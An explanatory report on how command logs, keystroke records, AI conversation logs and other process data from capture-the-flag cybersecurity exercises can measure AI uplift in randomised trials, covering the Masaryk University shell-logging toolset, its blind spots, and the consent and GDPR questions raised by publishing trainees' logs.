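# Command logs and process data from capture-the-flag platforms in AI uplift experiments

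## What can be recorded while someone attacks a practice target

A capture-the-flag exercise (CTF) is a practical test of computer-security skill. The organisers set up deliberately vulnerable programs, files or websites and hide a secret string of text, the flag, behind each weakness. A participant who finds and exploits the weakness can read the flag and submit it on a web page as proof. Most competitions set a time limit, give every team the same challenges and award more points for harder ones. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) describes competitions ranging from picoCTF, which is aimed at schools, to the expert contest at the DEF CON hacker convention.

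Each participant or team normally works in a sandbox, an isolated set of virtual machines where attacks cannot harm anyone else. Much of the work happens in a shell, a program that runs typed commands and prints the results. Bash is the usual shell on Linux. Metasploit, a widely used collection of ready-made attacks, has its own command line.

AI researchers use these exercises to measure uplift, the change in what people achieve that access to AI causes. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign participants to work with the AI (the AI arm) or without it (the control arm), so the two arms should be alike on average in skill, enthusiasm and everything else except the AI. If one arm then does better by more than luck would explain, the AI is the likely cause. Uplift can also be negative, meaning that the AI slowed people down.

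The number of flags captured is objective and easy to collect, but it does not measure partial progress. Someone who gave up after five minutes and someone who was one character away from the working command both score zero. This problem arose in a trial with 157 participants that Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Almost nobody in either arm finished the harder attacks, and the AI helped novices most on the first questions. A captured flag also does not show how the participant got it. They may have reasoned their way to it, guessed it, opened the worked solution or pasted in whatever an AI assistant suggested.

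Cybersecurity teachers faced this problem before AI researchers did. They could see from a wrong flag that a student had failed, but not what the student had misunderstood. So they began to collect process data, which is any record of how a participant worked.

### The layers of record

Platform events, the coarsest layer, are the actions a participant takes in the exercise's own web interface. On the KYPO Cyber Range, a training platform at Masaryk University in Brno, they include starting a task, submitting a right or wrong flag, taking a hint and opening the solution. In *Hands-on cybersecurity training behavior data for process mining*, Ošlejšek, Macák and Dočkalová Burská (2023) published the records of two exercises there, which averaged 31 and 41 platform events per trainee. So few events take up little space and are easy to read. In *Process Mining Analysis of Puzzle-Based Cybersecurity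 Training*, Macak, Oslejsek and Buhnova (2022) could tell from platform events that one task was hard, because every trainee in the sample took two hints and two trainees then gave up. The events don't show what those trainees had been trying.

A command log is a timestamped list of the lines entered in a shell or in a tool such as Metasploit. Trainees entered on average 53 Bash and 17 Metasploit commands in one of the two KYPO exercises, and 61 and 33 in the other. The university's logger copies each line to a central server just before the shell runs it, so it cannot capture the result. It also misses corrections made before pressing Enter, answers to prompts, mouse clicks, network traffic and changes to files (Švábenský, Vykopal and colleagues, 2021, *Toolset for Collecting Shell Commands and Its Application in Hands-on Cybersecurity Training*). The logs take up little space. The same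 group's public collection, *Dataset* (2023), holds 21,459 records from 275 trainees in about half a megabyte, including analysis software, which is under two kilobytes a person. The effort is in interpreting the logs, since someone has to know what each command was for.

Recording command output removes some of the guesswork, because the same search command may find every file or none. *Sabermetrics for Cyber*, by Rivera, Booz and Hammerstein, describes logging for a US government competition that saves both the command and its output, so an analyst can follow what the participant did and saw in the terminal. Output takes up much more space than input, and Mirkovic, Aggarwal and colleagues (2020) cut it off at 500 lines in *Using Terminal Histories to Monitor Student Progress on Hands-on Exercises*. They also had to write patterns for each exercise so that a computer could recognise success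 in the output.

The operating system can record every program it starts. These process-execution records include the programs that a script launches, whereas a command log may contain only the line that started the script. They omit commands that the shell runs itself, such as `cd`, which changes the current folder. Mirkovic and colleagues first used a process-execution recorder alongside a keystroke recorder and tried to match the two records line by line. The matching failed so often that 53% of the lines in their data had no timestamp, and they later dropped the process-execution recorder.

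Keystroke records contain half-typed commands and deletions. If the recorder also captures the clipboard, they contain pasted text, which is useful when an AI may have written it. However, someone must reconstruct the actual commands from backspaces and arrow keys, so Švábenský and colleagues consider keystrokes too fine-grained. The records may also cover only some of the machines that participants use. In GAMBiT, a research project on attackers' biases, skilled participants spent two eight-hour days inside a simulated company network of about forty machines. Beltz, Doty and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* that the keystroke records and shell histories cover only the machine on which each participant started.

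For the other machines, GAMBiT relied on network traffic. A packet capture records the messages that pass between machines, whichever program sent them, so it includes attacks launched from a graphical tool. It doesn't record work inside a single machine, and encryption can hide the content of the messages. The packet files are so large that the team posted them only for the first experiment and supplies the rest on request. *Guarding against malicious biased threats (GAMBiT) datasets* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2026) gives archive sizes, for all layers together, of 722.8 gigabytes for the 19 participants in the first experiment and 2.8 terabytes for the 20 in the third, or about 38 and 140 gigabytes per person.

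None of these layers gives a good view of someone working in a graphical program. Rivera and colleagues log which window is in use and for how long, which takes little effort. They compare two players on a forensics challenge. One solved it in 36 minutes, 19 of them in Autopsy (a program for examining disk images), and the other failed after 65 minutes, 56 of them in Autopsy. They conclude that the first player had the greater mastery of Autopsy, but the second player could equally have understood the program and misread the task, and a log of window titles can't distinguish the two explanations. Screen video could, since it records everything that appeared on the display, but somebody has to watch it. On his weblog, the programmer Simon Willison quotes a study of software developers in which researchers labelled 128 recordings by hand, 143 hours in total.

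Conversations with AI are the newest kind of record. Tang and colleagues gave 41 participants in a 24-hour competition an assistant whose server kept every prompt and reply, then analysed 2,299 messages qualitatively. Such text is easy to store but takes a long time to interpret. It shows what people asked for and how much of the work they handed over. The command log is needed to check whether they followed the advice, and neither record includes questions typed into another chatbot on a phone.

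### A constructed example

The two participants below are invented. Their tasks are adapted from a beginners' exercise that Mirkovic and colleagues used: find five image files whose names contain "intro" in some form, find the maker of the machine's processor, and find the free space on its disk. In this version, a program called `./answers` prints the flag once given all three answers. Each answer is a milestone, an intermediate state that shows progress towards the flag and that an analyst can recognise in the record.

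Participant A has no AI.

| Minute | Command or event | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | opens the exercise | |
| 2 | `ls` | lists the current folder |
| 4 | `locate intro` | finds three of the five files |
| 10 | `man locate` | opens the manual |
| 18 | `find . -name "*intro*"` | searches only the current folder |
| 25 | `find / -name "*intro*"` | misses names with capital letters |
| 33 | `man find` | opens the manual |
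| 40 | `find / -iname "*intro*"` | finds all five files |
| 46 | `lscpu` | gives the processor's maker |
| 50 | `du -sh /home` | gives the size of one folder |
| 57 | `df -h` | gives the free space |
| 66 | `./answers` | prints the flag |
| 70 | submits the flag | correct |

Participant B has an AI assistant.

| Minute | Command or event | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | opens the exercise | |
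| 26 | `find / -iname "*intro*"` | finds all five files |
| 28 | `lscpu` | gives the processor's maker |
| 30 | `lsblk` | gives disk sizes, not free space |
| 38 | `man lsblk` | opens the manual |
| 47 | `lsblk -b` | gives the same sizes in bytes |
| 58 | `df -h` | gives the free space |
| 66 | `./answers` | prints the flag |
| 70 | submits the flag | correct |

A's mistakes are realistic. In the logs of Mirkovic and colleagues, 16% of failed attempts on this exercise used `locate`, which cannot find all the files. Another common error was using `find -name`, which is case-sensitive.

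The time to first relevant command runs from opening the exercise to the first line that attempts a milestone, whether or not it works. A's `locate` counts as an attempt, but `ls` doesn't. The time to a milestone runs from the same start to the line that reaches it. A dead end is a stretch of work on an approach that contributes to no later milestone, timed here from the first command on that approach to the first command on another. A has two, `locate` (minutes 4 to 18) and `du` (minutes 50 to 57), for a total of 21 minutes out of 70. The failed `find` commands are not a dead end, because A corrected them into the one that worked. B has one dead end, 28 minutes on `lsblk`. Dead ends are easy to identify by eye in a dozen lines but much harder in thousands. The longest idle gap is the longest interval between two successive events in the record.

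| Measure | A, without AI | B, with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to first relevant command | 4 min | 26 min |
| Time to the five files | 40 min | 26 min |
| Time to the processor's maker | 46 min | 28 min |
| Time to the free space | 57 min | 58 min |
| Share of time in dead ends | 30% | 40% |
| Longest idle gap | 9 min | 26 min |

A and B each captured one flag and finished at the same time, but their milestone times differ. B had the first answer 14 minutes before A and the second 18 minutes before A, then lost the whole lead on the third.

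The command log alone doesn't show whether B was working or away from the desk during the 26-minute gap. If the server also kept B's messages to the assistant, at minutes 3, 9, 16, 22, 29, 34, 43 and 52, adding them to the record would cut B's longest gap to 8 minutes. They would also explain the dead end if the assistant's reply at minute 29 recommended `lsblk`. A has no such additional record. If A had spent 26 minutes reading a web forum, the log would have been empty for that time, so a trial that saves AI conversations but not web searches will make its control arm look idler than it was.

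Other measures are based on commands instead of minutes. Vinlove, Mache and Weiss (2020), in *Predicting Student Success in Cybersecurity Exercises With a Support Vector Classifier*, used the average number of commands between milestones (3.3 for A and 2.0 for B, counting every line), the longest run of near-identical commands, and the edit distance to a command known to work. Edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one line into another. A's attempt at minute 25 was one letter short of the command that succeeded at minute 40, so even if time had run out at minute 39, the edit distance would have shown how close A came. Using the three measures together, they predicted with 80% accuracy whether a student would finish the exercise. They had expected weaker students to repeat themselves more, but found no such pattern and concluded that repetition may be a poor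 sign of frustration.

### Three questions for a trial

Measures like these can support a claim about uplift only if researchers record the activity faithfully. Sandboxes are temporary, and Mirkovic and colleagues lost the records of up to two thirds of the students on an exercise. In some cases, a student had shut the experiment down before anyone copied the logs. Even a complete record can still mislead, because Macak and colleagues found that a small difference between machines' clocks is enough to put events in the wrong order.

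Švábenský and colleagues are cautious about inferring a trainee's strategy from their command logs. The logs can indicate that a trainee had a problem but not why, and a trainee may keep working after the last logged command.

Comparing one person without AI (A) to one person with it (B) can't show that AI caused the difference between them, since B may just have known `find` better. A trial with many people and random assignment can, provided that the control arm really does without AI and that nobody updates the model partway through. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) discusses both of these threats, among others. Process data is also harder to interpret than flags. A correct `find` command from A is fair evidence that A had learned how `find` works, but B may have pasted the same command from the AI's answer without understanding it.

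## The Masaryk University tool for logging shell commands

In 2021, Švábenský and colleagues released an open-source toolset that sends a copy of every line a trainee enters in Bash or Metasploit to a central server. Teachers can read the log during the exercise or analyse it afterwards. Other groups had already built command loggers, and their difficulties help explain the toolset's design.

### Earlier loggers

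Bash keeps a history file of the commands a user enters, so the simplest command log is a copy of that file. *Evaluating Two Approaches to Assessing Student Progress in Cybersecurity Exercises* (Švábenský, Vykopal and colleagues, 2021) compares two kinds of automatically generated progress graph and reports how 22 instructors judged them. According to the paper, teachers who used EDURange, an American platform for security exercises, collected students' histories and drew graphs of each student's progress by hand. A history file contains no output and, by default, no times. Each machine also keeps its own file, so if twenty students use three machines each, someone has to gather and merge sixty files.

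Labtainers, a set of security labs from the Naval Postgraduate School in California, records more. Each lab runs in containers (lightweight, isolated Linux systems) on the student's own computer. *Labtainers* (Irvine, Thompson and colleagues, 2017) describes functions that intercept each Bash command before it runs. For selected programs, the functions use `tee`, a standard utility, to copy the input and output to files. According to a guide from the school, they skip operating system programs by default, so they don't record the output of `ls` unless the lab's designer asks for it.

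The student sends the instructor a zip file when the lab is over, so the instructor can't see anything while the student is working. Irvine and colleagues left time out of the automatic assessment because they wanted students to explore at their own pace. A student meets a goal by reaching it once, no matter how many attempts fail first. Those choices suit homework, but a researcher who wanted to compare speed or dead ends would have to go back to the timestamped files.

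Researchers on DETERLab, a network testbed at the University of Southern California, wanted to record both the input and output of every command. *Measuring Student Learning On Network Testbeds*, an early two-page account by Lepe, Aggarwal and colleagues, compares four recorders and reports that only ttylog captured both in every situation the researchers cared about. Ttylog uses a debugging tool called strace to read each character that passes through the terminal. According to *ttylog 0.85.readme*, it needs administrator rights and works only for people who connect over SSH (an encrypted remote login), not at the machine's own console.

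The first DETERLab version lost many timestamps and many students' records. To fix this, Mirkovic and colleagues changed ttylog to record the time, user, current folder and terminal window itself. They also moved the logs from a folder tied to the student's experiment to one that outlasts it. They used permanent storage when they brought the system to EDURange as well.

### From the Enter key to the central server

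The Masaryk group wanted to record whole command lines instead of keystrokes and to collect them in one place, so that the logs weren't spread across a file on every machine. Skrášek (2020) built a command recorder that organisers could install with Ansible, a program that configures many machines from one set of scripts. Švábenský supervised this work, a thesis titled *Infrastruktura pro zaznamenávání příkazového řádku během kyberbezpečnostního tréninku*. A year later, Švábenský and colleagues published a toolset of three Ansible projects, one each for Bash logging, Metasploit logging and forwarding the entries.

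The Bash logger relies on a prompt variable. The best-known prompt variable, `PS1`, holds the text that Bash displays when it is ready for a command. `PS0` holds text that Bash displays after reading a command and before running it. These variables can also contain commands, which Bash runs when it expands the variable to work out what to display. A command inside `PS0` therefore runs once for every line the trainee enters.

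Suppose a trainee enters `nmap --help`. This command prints the instructions for Nmap, a program that scans networks for machines and the services they offer. Before running the command, Bash expands `PS0`, which contains a call to `logger`, a standard Linux program that writes messages to the system log. `logger` records the text of the command, along with details such as the current folder.

A background program, rsyslogd, picks up the message and forwards it using Syslog, a standard protocol for sending log entries between computers. Each machine in the sandbox connects to a training network, where trainees attack their targets, and a separate management network, which carries the log entries. Logging therefore adds no traffic to the network that trainees scan. The entries go first to a Syslog server inside the sandbox and then to central storage, which collects entries from all sandboxes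 and saves them as JSON, a plain-text format made of named fields. For a simpler setup, organisers can send entries straight to central storage.

Metasploit needs its own logger because Bash does not read the commands a trainee types inside Metasploit. Without it, an hour's work there could appear in the log as only `msfconsole`, the command that starts Metasploit.

If the connection fails, the machine holds new entries in memory and sends them when the connection returns. Those entries are lost if an organiser deletes the machine during the outage. Once an entry reaches central storage, a trainee can't remove it by editing the local log, and it isn't lost when someone shuts down the sandbox, as entries were on DETERLab.

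On KYPO, whether the transfer is encrypted depends on the configuration, although the group describes it as signed and encrypted. KYPO CRP's *Ansible role* for the log server supports three ways of sending entries, and only TLS, the protocol that secure websites use, encrypts them. An operator has to select TLS and supply a certificate. UDP, one of the other two, does not resend lost messages, so a trial that used it could lose commands without any error message.

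### One record, field by field

The `nmap --help` command above comes from the group's paper, which prints the resulting record:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `timestamp` | `2020-07-03T08:09:25+01:00` | date, time and offset from universal time |
| `username` | `root` | account that entered the command |
| `hostname` | `attacker` | name of the machine |
| `ip` | `10.1.135.83` | network address of the machine |
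| `wd` | `/home` | working directory, the folder the trainee was in |
| `cmd` | `nmap --help` | the whole line, including options |
| `cmd_type` | `bash-command` | Bash or Metasploit |
| `sandbox_id` | `1` | number of the sandbox |

The working directory is necessary because the same command can refer to different files in different folders. The account name is the same in every sandbox, so it doesn't identify anyone, which makes the logs easier to anonymise. Only the sandbox number connects a command to a trainee.

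The machine's name in each log entry can partly make up for the missing output. The toolset logs commands on every Linux machine that a trainee reaches, so if someone enters an `ssh` command on the attacking machine and the next entry comes from the target, the login almost certainly worked.

That inference depends on the order of the lines, which depends on the machines' clocks. If the target's clock were five seconds slow, the trainee's first command there could appear to come before the `ssh` command that opened the connection. Timestamps can be precise to the microsecond, but that doesn't help to order commands across machines unless their clocks agree, so organisers must synchronise the clocks when they use the toolset. Analysts also need to check each timestamp's offset from universal time. This record has an offset of one hour, but Czech clocks in July are two hours ahead, so an analyst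 who assumed Czech time would place the command an hour too early.

The log does not show which terminal window a command came from. If a trainee runs a scan in one window and reads a manual in another, the commands from both appear in a single list. The revised DETERLab recorder notes the window for each line.

### The first 50 trainees

Between December 2019 and July 2020, Švábenský and colleagues logged shell commands from 50 people in four training sessions of about two hours each. The participants were university students, security professionals and finalists of a Czech cybersecurity competition for young people. All were unpaid volunteers. They played one of eight games written by students at the university. The games had different stories but the same vulnerabilities.

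In each game, the trainee scanned a network with Nmap, found a vulnerable service and used Metasploit to break into the machine running it. That machine contained a private SSH key, a file that works like a password for logging in elsewhere. A passphrase protected the key, so the trainee had to guess the passphrase with John the Ripper, a password-cracking program whose command is `john`, and then use the key to enter another machine.

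The toolset recorded 4,439 commands:

| Per trainee | Minimum | Median | Mean | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bash commands | 4 | 45 | 62.4 | 266 |
| Metasploit commands | 0 | 17 | 26.4 | 213 |
| All commands | 5 | 68 | 88.8 | 358 |
| Minutes from first to last command | 16 | 77 | 108 | 1,169 |

The number of commands varied too much between trainees (standard deviation 74.9) to make a good main outcome for a trial. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 220 people in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 20 commands. A group with more similar backgrounds would vary less. The count also rose with the time spent (rank correlation 0.79), so a high count may just mean that someone kept going for longer.

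A fifth of the commands were `ls` or `cd`, which list a folder's contents and move to another folder. These are little help in understanding anyone's attack. Commands that ran security tools were more informative, and two authors who teach security reviewed how people had used them.

Trainees ran `nmap` 240 times. They gave no target 14 times and used an option that turns off the port scan 13 times, although the task was to scan ports. They scanned a router 7 times, got one digit of the address wrong 8 times, and tried to scan addresses outside the sandbox 9 times. A trainee who omits the target may not know how the command works, while a wrong digit is probably a slip. Counting failed tasks would not distinguish these two errors.

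Trainees ran `john` 201 times, and their most common mistakes were leaving out the wordlist and pointing the program at a folder instead of a file. After cracking the passphrase, they usually had no trouble logging in with `ssh`.

A Metasploit user finds an attack module with `search`, selects it with `use`, fills in its options with `set` and starts it with `run` or `exploit`, in that order. Some trainees set options before choosing a module or launched the attack before setting any. Others chose the wrong module, or entered the target's address in `LHOST`, which should hold the attacker's address. These errors are easy to see in a log because the commands have a correct order. The paper does not give the number of trainees who made each error.

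### First commands and gaps

For 30 of the 50 trainees, the first command was `nmap`, and half of those 30 gave it a correct target. Five others began by checking the network with `ifconfig` or `ping`. The lack of a target isn't always a mistake, as the beginning of one trainee's log shows:

| Time | Command | Explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0:00 | `nmap --help` | prints the instructions |
| 0:55 | `nmap 172.18.1.5` | scans one machine |
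| 3:11 | `pwd` | prints the name of the current folder |
| 3:14 | `ls` | lists the folder |
| 3:26 | `nmap --help` | prints the instructions again |
| 4:10 | `nmap -sVp 10000 172.18.1.5` | runs two options together by mistake |
| 4:17 | `nmap -sV -p 10000 172.18.1.5` | separates the options |

This trainee read the instructions first. The last two lines are seven seconds apart, so the trainee seems to have noticed the mistake immediately.

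On average, a trainee's median gap between commands was 15 seconds and the mean gap was 73 seconds. The mean is higher because of a few long pauses. The group suggests several explanations for these gaps. A gap near zero may mean that the trainee pasted a command or pressed the up arrow to repeat the previous one. Short gaps can come from quick corrections or from trial and error by someone who doesn't know the tool. A long gap may mean that the trainee has lost interest, needs help or has a technical problem.

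Reuse of a command with the up arrow is easy to tell from pasting, because the new line is usually identical to the last one, while pasted text often differs. Quick correction is harder to tell from trial and error, because both produce similar lines a few seconds apart. Someone correcting a slip should reach a working command within one or two attempts, but the log doesn't record which commands worked.

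One trainee's first and last commands were 1,169 minutes apart, more than 19 hours, although the sessions lasted about two. The longest gap between two commands, 632 minutes, must belong to the same person, because the standard deviation the group reports is too small for a second trainee to have had such a long record. Without this trainee, the mean time would fall from 108 minutes to about 87. Researchers who compare average times between an AI arm and a control arm need to decide in advance how to treat such breaks, because a single break can change the result by more than the AI does.

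### Limits of logging typed commands

Because `logger` runs before the command does, the log contains neither the command's output nor its return code, the number that indicates whether a Linux program succeeded or failed. A correctly written `exploit` command can therefore appear in the log whether or not the attack worked. Analysts have to infer success from later events, such as a command run on the target machine or a correct flag.

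The record also gives each command's start time but not its end time. In the table above, 136 seconds pass between the first scan and `pwd`. The scan may have run for most of that time, or it may have finished quickly while the trainee read the results. `john` can spend minutes trying passwords, so a trainee who seems idle may be correctly waiting for it to finish. The toolset does not record Ctrl+C, which stops a running program, so a scan that the trainee abandoned after two seconds looks the same as one that finished.

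The log omits everything that happens before the trainee presses Enter, so time spent composing a difficult line appears as a gap. This is a serious omission in a study of AI assistance, because the record is the same whether a participant worked out a line for two minutes or copied it from a chatbot after two minutes.

The toolset logs only commands entered at an interactive Bash prompt. If a trainee scans the network with a graphical program, the log contains no `nmap` command. It also omits anything typed in response to a program's prompt, so it doesn't show whether a trainee entered the correct passphrase or tried six wrong ones. The toolset relies on the Bash variable `PS0`, so it does not cover other shells. Bash uses `PS0` only in interactive sessions, so a script with fifty commands appears as one line, and an AI agent that runs commands outside an interactive session might leave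 no record of them.

Several people can share a sandbox, but their commands all have the same sandbox number. In a team with an AI assistant, one member might ask the assistant questions while another types, and the log would not show who did what. A trial that measures individuals therefore needs a sandbox for each person. If people work in teams, the researchers should assign each whole team to one arm of the trial and analyse the results by team.

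A trainee with administrator rights can change the logging or turn it off. The account in the published record is `root`, the administrator account, so ordinary participants may well have these rights. The group expects an instructor to notice if entries stop arriving. An instructor probably would notice a log that stays empty, but a ten-minute gap could also mean that the participant was reading a manual. A participant could also add false entries, since `logger` accepts any text. Most classroom volunteers have no reason to tamper with the log, but participants in a trial with prize money might, particularly if the rules forbid something that would show up in it.

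A trainee may keep working after the last command, so a measured time of 77 minutes is a minimum. This could bias a comparison between arms if, for example, people without AI typically end with a long search for help and people with AI typically end by running a command the AI suggested.

Švábenský and colleagues proposed explanations for the mistakes they found but did not interview the trainees to check them.

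### Prior knowledge or outside help

Some trainees selected the correct Metasploit module immediately, without searching for it. The group writes that this "suggests previous knowledge of the attack or outside help". None of the 50 trainees had played any of the games before, but they could have met the same vulnerability elsewhere, found the module's name on the web, or heard it from someone who had played earlier. Whether a trainee had previous knowledge or outside help may not matter much to a teacher, because the trainee needs no help with that step either way, but it matters a great deal in a trial of AI assistance, which studies the effect of outside help.

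The ambiguity doesn't prevent a comparison between the arms of a trial. Suppose each arm has 100 people, and 10 in the control arm and 35 in the AI arm select the right module without searching. Random assignment should give each arm about the same number of people who already know the attack, so the difference of 25 is an estimate, subject to uncertainty from chance, of how many more people skipped the search because they had access to AI.

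The researchers can't tell from the log which people the AI helped. About 10 of the 35 would probably have gone straight to the module anyway, and their commands look the same as everyone else's. An analyst who counted all 35 as cases of AI use would be wrong about more than a quarter of them. The log alone is also not a good basis for comparing people who used the AI's advice with people who didn't, because the first group would include people who were already experts.

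Outside help in the control arm causes a different problem by making the AI look less useful in the log than it was. If five of the arm's 10 quick selections came from a chatbot on a participant's phone, the arm would have had only five without any AI, and the true difference would be 30.

Researchers can reduce the uncertainty by asking participants beforehand about their experience with Metasploit and with the particular vulnerability. They can also save the AI arm's conversations and check whether the module's name appeared there before the participant typed it. Even then, a participant may have asked the AI to confirm something they already knew.

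### What the platform records today

The platform's public documentation, KYPO CRP's *Logs*, lists nearly the same fields for a command as the record above, plus a number for the pool of sandboxes. It lists no output or return code, so the main limit of the 2021 design remains. The two command types it lists are Bash and Metasploit. There is none for Windows, although KYPO CRP (2021) announced that sandboxes could include Windows machines. The original toolset works only on Linux.

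The platform events fill some of the gaps in the command log. KYPO CRP distinguishes eleven types of event in an ordinary exercise. The event that marks the end of a run gives an end time that doesn't depend on the last command, although a trainee may stop working before closing the run. When a trainee submits a wrong flag, the platform saves the submitted text and the number of earlier wrong answers.

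Event and command records both include the sandbox number when the exercise runs in the cloud, so an analyst can combine them. The analyst has to match the time formats, because the example events give the time in milliseconds since 1970 and the example commands give it as a date in universal time. The analyst can then at least see whether a trainee opened the solution just before selecting the right Metasploit module, which would answer one version of the question about outside help.

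KYPO CRP (2023) describes an update that added an automatic check that logging works and a timeline that shows instructors each trainee's commands during the training. The check is valuable for a trial because researchers can't repeat a session with the same participants if they find out afterwards that many of the logs are empty.

The university has since ended active development of KYPO. Its successor is CyberRangeCZ, a name first used as the brand for KYPO CRP's training services. The KYPO CRP project describes the new platform as enhanced and compatible with the old one. The old log formats therefore probably still work, but some fields may differ, so researchers planning a trial on CyberRangeCZ should run a test command and inspect the record.

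A newer system from Brno University of Technology also monitors trainees' web browsing, the source of much of their outside help. *Passive Monitoring of a Sandbox Environment During Hands-On Cybersecurity Training* (Lazarov, Morawiec and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with 56 participants that recorded both their commands and the domains they visited. The team first monitored DNS, the service that translates website names into network addresses, but this produced many irrelevant entries, and filtering them out also removed relevant ones. They then wrote a browser extension that records visited domains directly, and found that the monitoring used little memory or processor time. In an uplift trial, such an extension could show that a participant in the control arm opened a chatbot's website inside the sandbox, though the domain alone would not show what the participant asked.

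## Publishing the commands of 175 trainees: consent and privacy

In July 2021, Švábenský and colleagues put their trainees' command logs online for anyone to download. The accompanying article, *Dataset of Shell Commands Used by Participants of Hands-on Cybersecurity Training* (2021), describes 13,446 commands from 175 trainees in 27 training sessions. On average, there were about 77 commands per trainee and six or seven trainees per session. The commands come from Metasploit and two Linux shells, Bash and ZSH. Each record contains the kinds of detail shown in the previous section. The group hoped that researchers would use the data to study learning and to test software that detects intruders.

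Švábenský and colleagues added data from 100 trainees in the third version of the dataset and removed 303 invalid or duplicate records in the fourth. The archive still links to the earlier versions, so a trainee's commands deleted from the newest version would remain in the older ones unless the archive took those down too. Researchers who publish logs this way can't promise participants that their data will be fully removed on request.

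### Consent and the ethics committee's waiver

The group explains its consent procedure in the 50-trainee study, whose data it also published. Before the sessions, the researchers discussed the study with the university's ethics committee, which granted a waiver because they did not intend to collect personal information. Trainees still agreed to the anonymised data collection and could stop at any time.

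The usernames were generic, and the logger recorded nothing about the trainees' own computers. But trainees could type anything, so Švábenský and colleagues read through the commands to look for personal details. One student had typed his real university login, which they anonymised.

The logs therefore did contain personal information, although the waiver was based on the assumption that they wouldn't. One case in 50 is too few for a reliable estimate, but at the same rate there would be three or four such cases among 175 trainees. A login is also relatively easy to notice, whereas a nickname or a password typed at the wrong prompt can look like any other mistyped command.

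Agreeing to data collection is different from agreeing to publication. Nnamoko, Korkontzelos and colleagues report in *A behaviour biometrics dataset for user identification and authentication* that their participants consented specifically to the publication of their data. For *A dataset of human and AI-generated rubric evaluations for formative programming assessment*, an ethics committee approved the study first and the public release separately. A second approval suits an AI trial well because nobody knows beforehand what participants will tell the AI. It delays the release somewhat, but it lets the committee judge the data actually collected.

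Researchers also need a way to find the data of someone who withdraws. In *Neurophysiological and emotional influences on team communication and metacognitive cyber situational awareness*, a study of a military cyber exercise, participants made up their own identification codes, and the researchers promised to delete the data of anyone who withdrew. Such codes let researchers delete one person's data without keeping a list of names, if the person remembers the code. However, withdrawals can bias a trial if people who did badly are more likely to withdraw from one arm than from the other. Researchers should therefore set a deadline for withdrawing, report the number of withdrawals in each arm, and then destroy any remaining link between codes and people.

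According to *Student Assessment in Cybersecurity Training Automated by Pattern Mining and Clustering* (2023), which covers 113 trainees in 18 sessions, anonymisation made it impossible to follow a trainee into later sessions. An uplift trial that anonymised its data in the same way could not test whether people who had learned with an AI still knew the commands a month later.

### What could identify someone in a small class

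Švábenský, Vykopal and colleagues (2023), in *Shell Commands Used by Participants of Hands-on Cybersecurity Training*, write that "the data are anonymous and cannot be linked to specific individuals". This is probably true of nearly every trainee if the reader is a stranger who has only the files, but a classmate knows much more and might recognize someone.

The date of a session narrows the search. Švábenský and colleagues describe a remote summer school in July 2020 with 20 participants, all undergraduates or advanced high school students. Ošlejšek and colleagues give the exact date of one exercise, 4 May 2022, whose 48 participants were all computer science students at one university. Anyone who attended one of these sessions could find it by its date and would then have at most 19 or 47 other people to consider.

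A classmate may then need to remember only one detail about a trainee to identify their trace. If one person left 40 minutes early, the classmate can look for the trace that stops 40 minutes before the rest. A rare habit would also identify someone, such as typing `cls`, the Windows command for clearing the screen, on every Linux machine. Some trainees might type a name that identifies them, for example by trying to download a script from their own account on a code-sharing site.

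Exact times are particularly revealing. The 20 people at the summer school entered 2,382 commands in two hours, about one per person per minute. A trainee might post two screenshots, each showing the exact second of a command. If everyone's commands were spread evenly over the session, the chance that any of the other 19 had also entered commands in both of those seconds would be about 0.5%. If the log gave only the minute, seven or eight others would match. These figures are rough because real commands come in bursts. The text of the commands would narrow the search further.

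Dropping the seconds from the timestamps is therefore a useful safeguard, but it makes short delays impossible to measure. For the seven opening commands in the previous section, the total time hardly changes, but the median gap falls from 28 seconds to zero. The trainee's seven-second correction of a mistyped option also looks the same as a correction that took most of a minute.

Researchers could instead publish the time since each trainee's first command. This keeps every gap between commands and hides the date, but analysts can no longer check whether a network failure or an update to the AI model affected everyone at the same moment. Someone who has two of a trainee's screenshots and knows how many seconds apart they were taken can also still use the gaps to identify the trainee. Ošlejšek and colleagues published relative times to make traces easier to compare, but these don't protect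 privacy because the original times were included too.

A classmate who finds a trainee's trace can read every mistake in it. For a student, that may only be embarrassing, but some of the group's trainees were security professionals, whose employers might be interested in those mistakes. The group reports searching for personal details that trainees had typed but does not report trying to re-identify anyone, so it is unknown how many of the 175 a classmate could identify. The researchers could test this with little effort by asking former trainees to look for a friend's trace, with the friend's permission.

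### Anonymous and pseudonymous data in EU law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to information about an identified or identifiable person. Pseudonymous data has codes in place of names, but existing additional information could link those codes to people. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, which relates to no identifiable person.

Recital 26, part of the law's preamble, sets out the test for telling them apart. Recitals are not binding in themselves, as ISW Legal's *Recital 26* explains, but they help to interpret the law. The test is whether the holder of the data or another person could identify someone by any means they are reasonably likely to use, including singling the person out, given the cost, time and available technology.

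It was unclear whose knowledge counts, and the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the question in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), a case about a nearly identical rule for EU institutions. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from the shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It sent 1,104 comments to the consultancy Deloitte, each labelled with a random code, and only the Board could connect the codes to names. Several people complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

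The Court decided in September 2025 that pseudonymous data is not always personal data for everyone. The comments were still personal data for the Board, which had the key. They might not be for Deloitte if it could neither undo the coding nor identify the commenters by other means, such as cross-checking the comments against other information. The Board still had to tell the commenters about Deloitte, because that duty applied when it collected the comments and knew who was writing. The case then returned to a lower court, where both sides withdrew it, according to Digital Watch's *SRB GDPR case withdrawn from EU court*. As a result, no court decided whether Deloitte could have identified anyone.

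In a command log, the sandbox number serves as the random code. The platform events that Ošlejšek and colleagues describe contain both a sandbox number and a user number. If the university still holds account records linking those numbers to people, the log is personal data for the university, even if it is anonymous for a researcher in another country.

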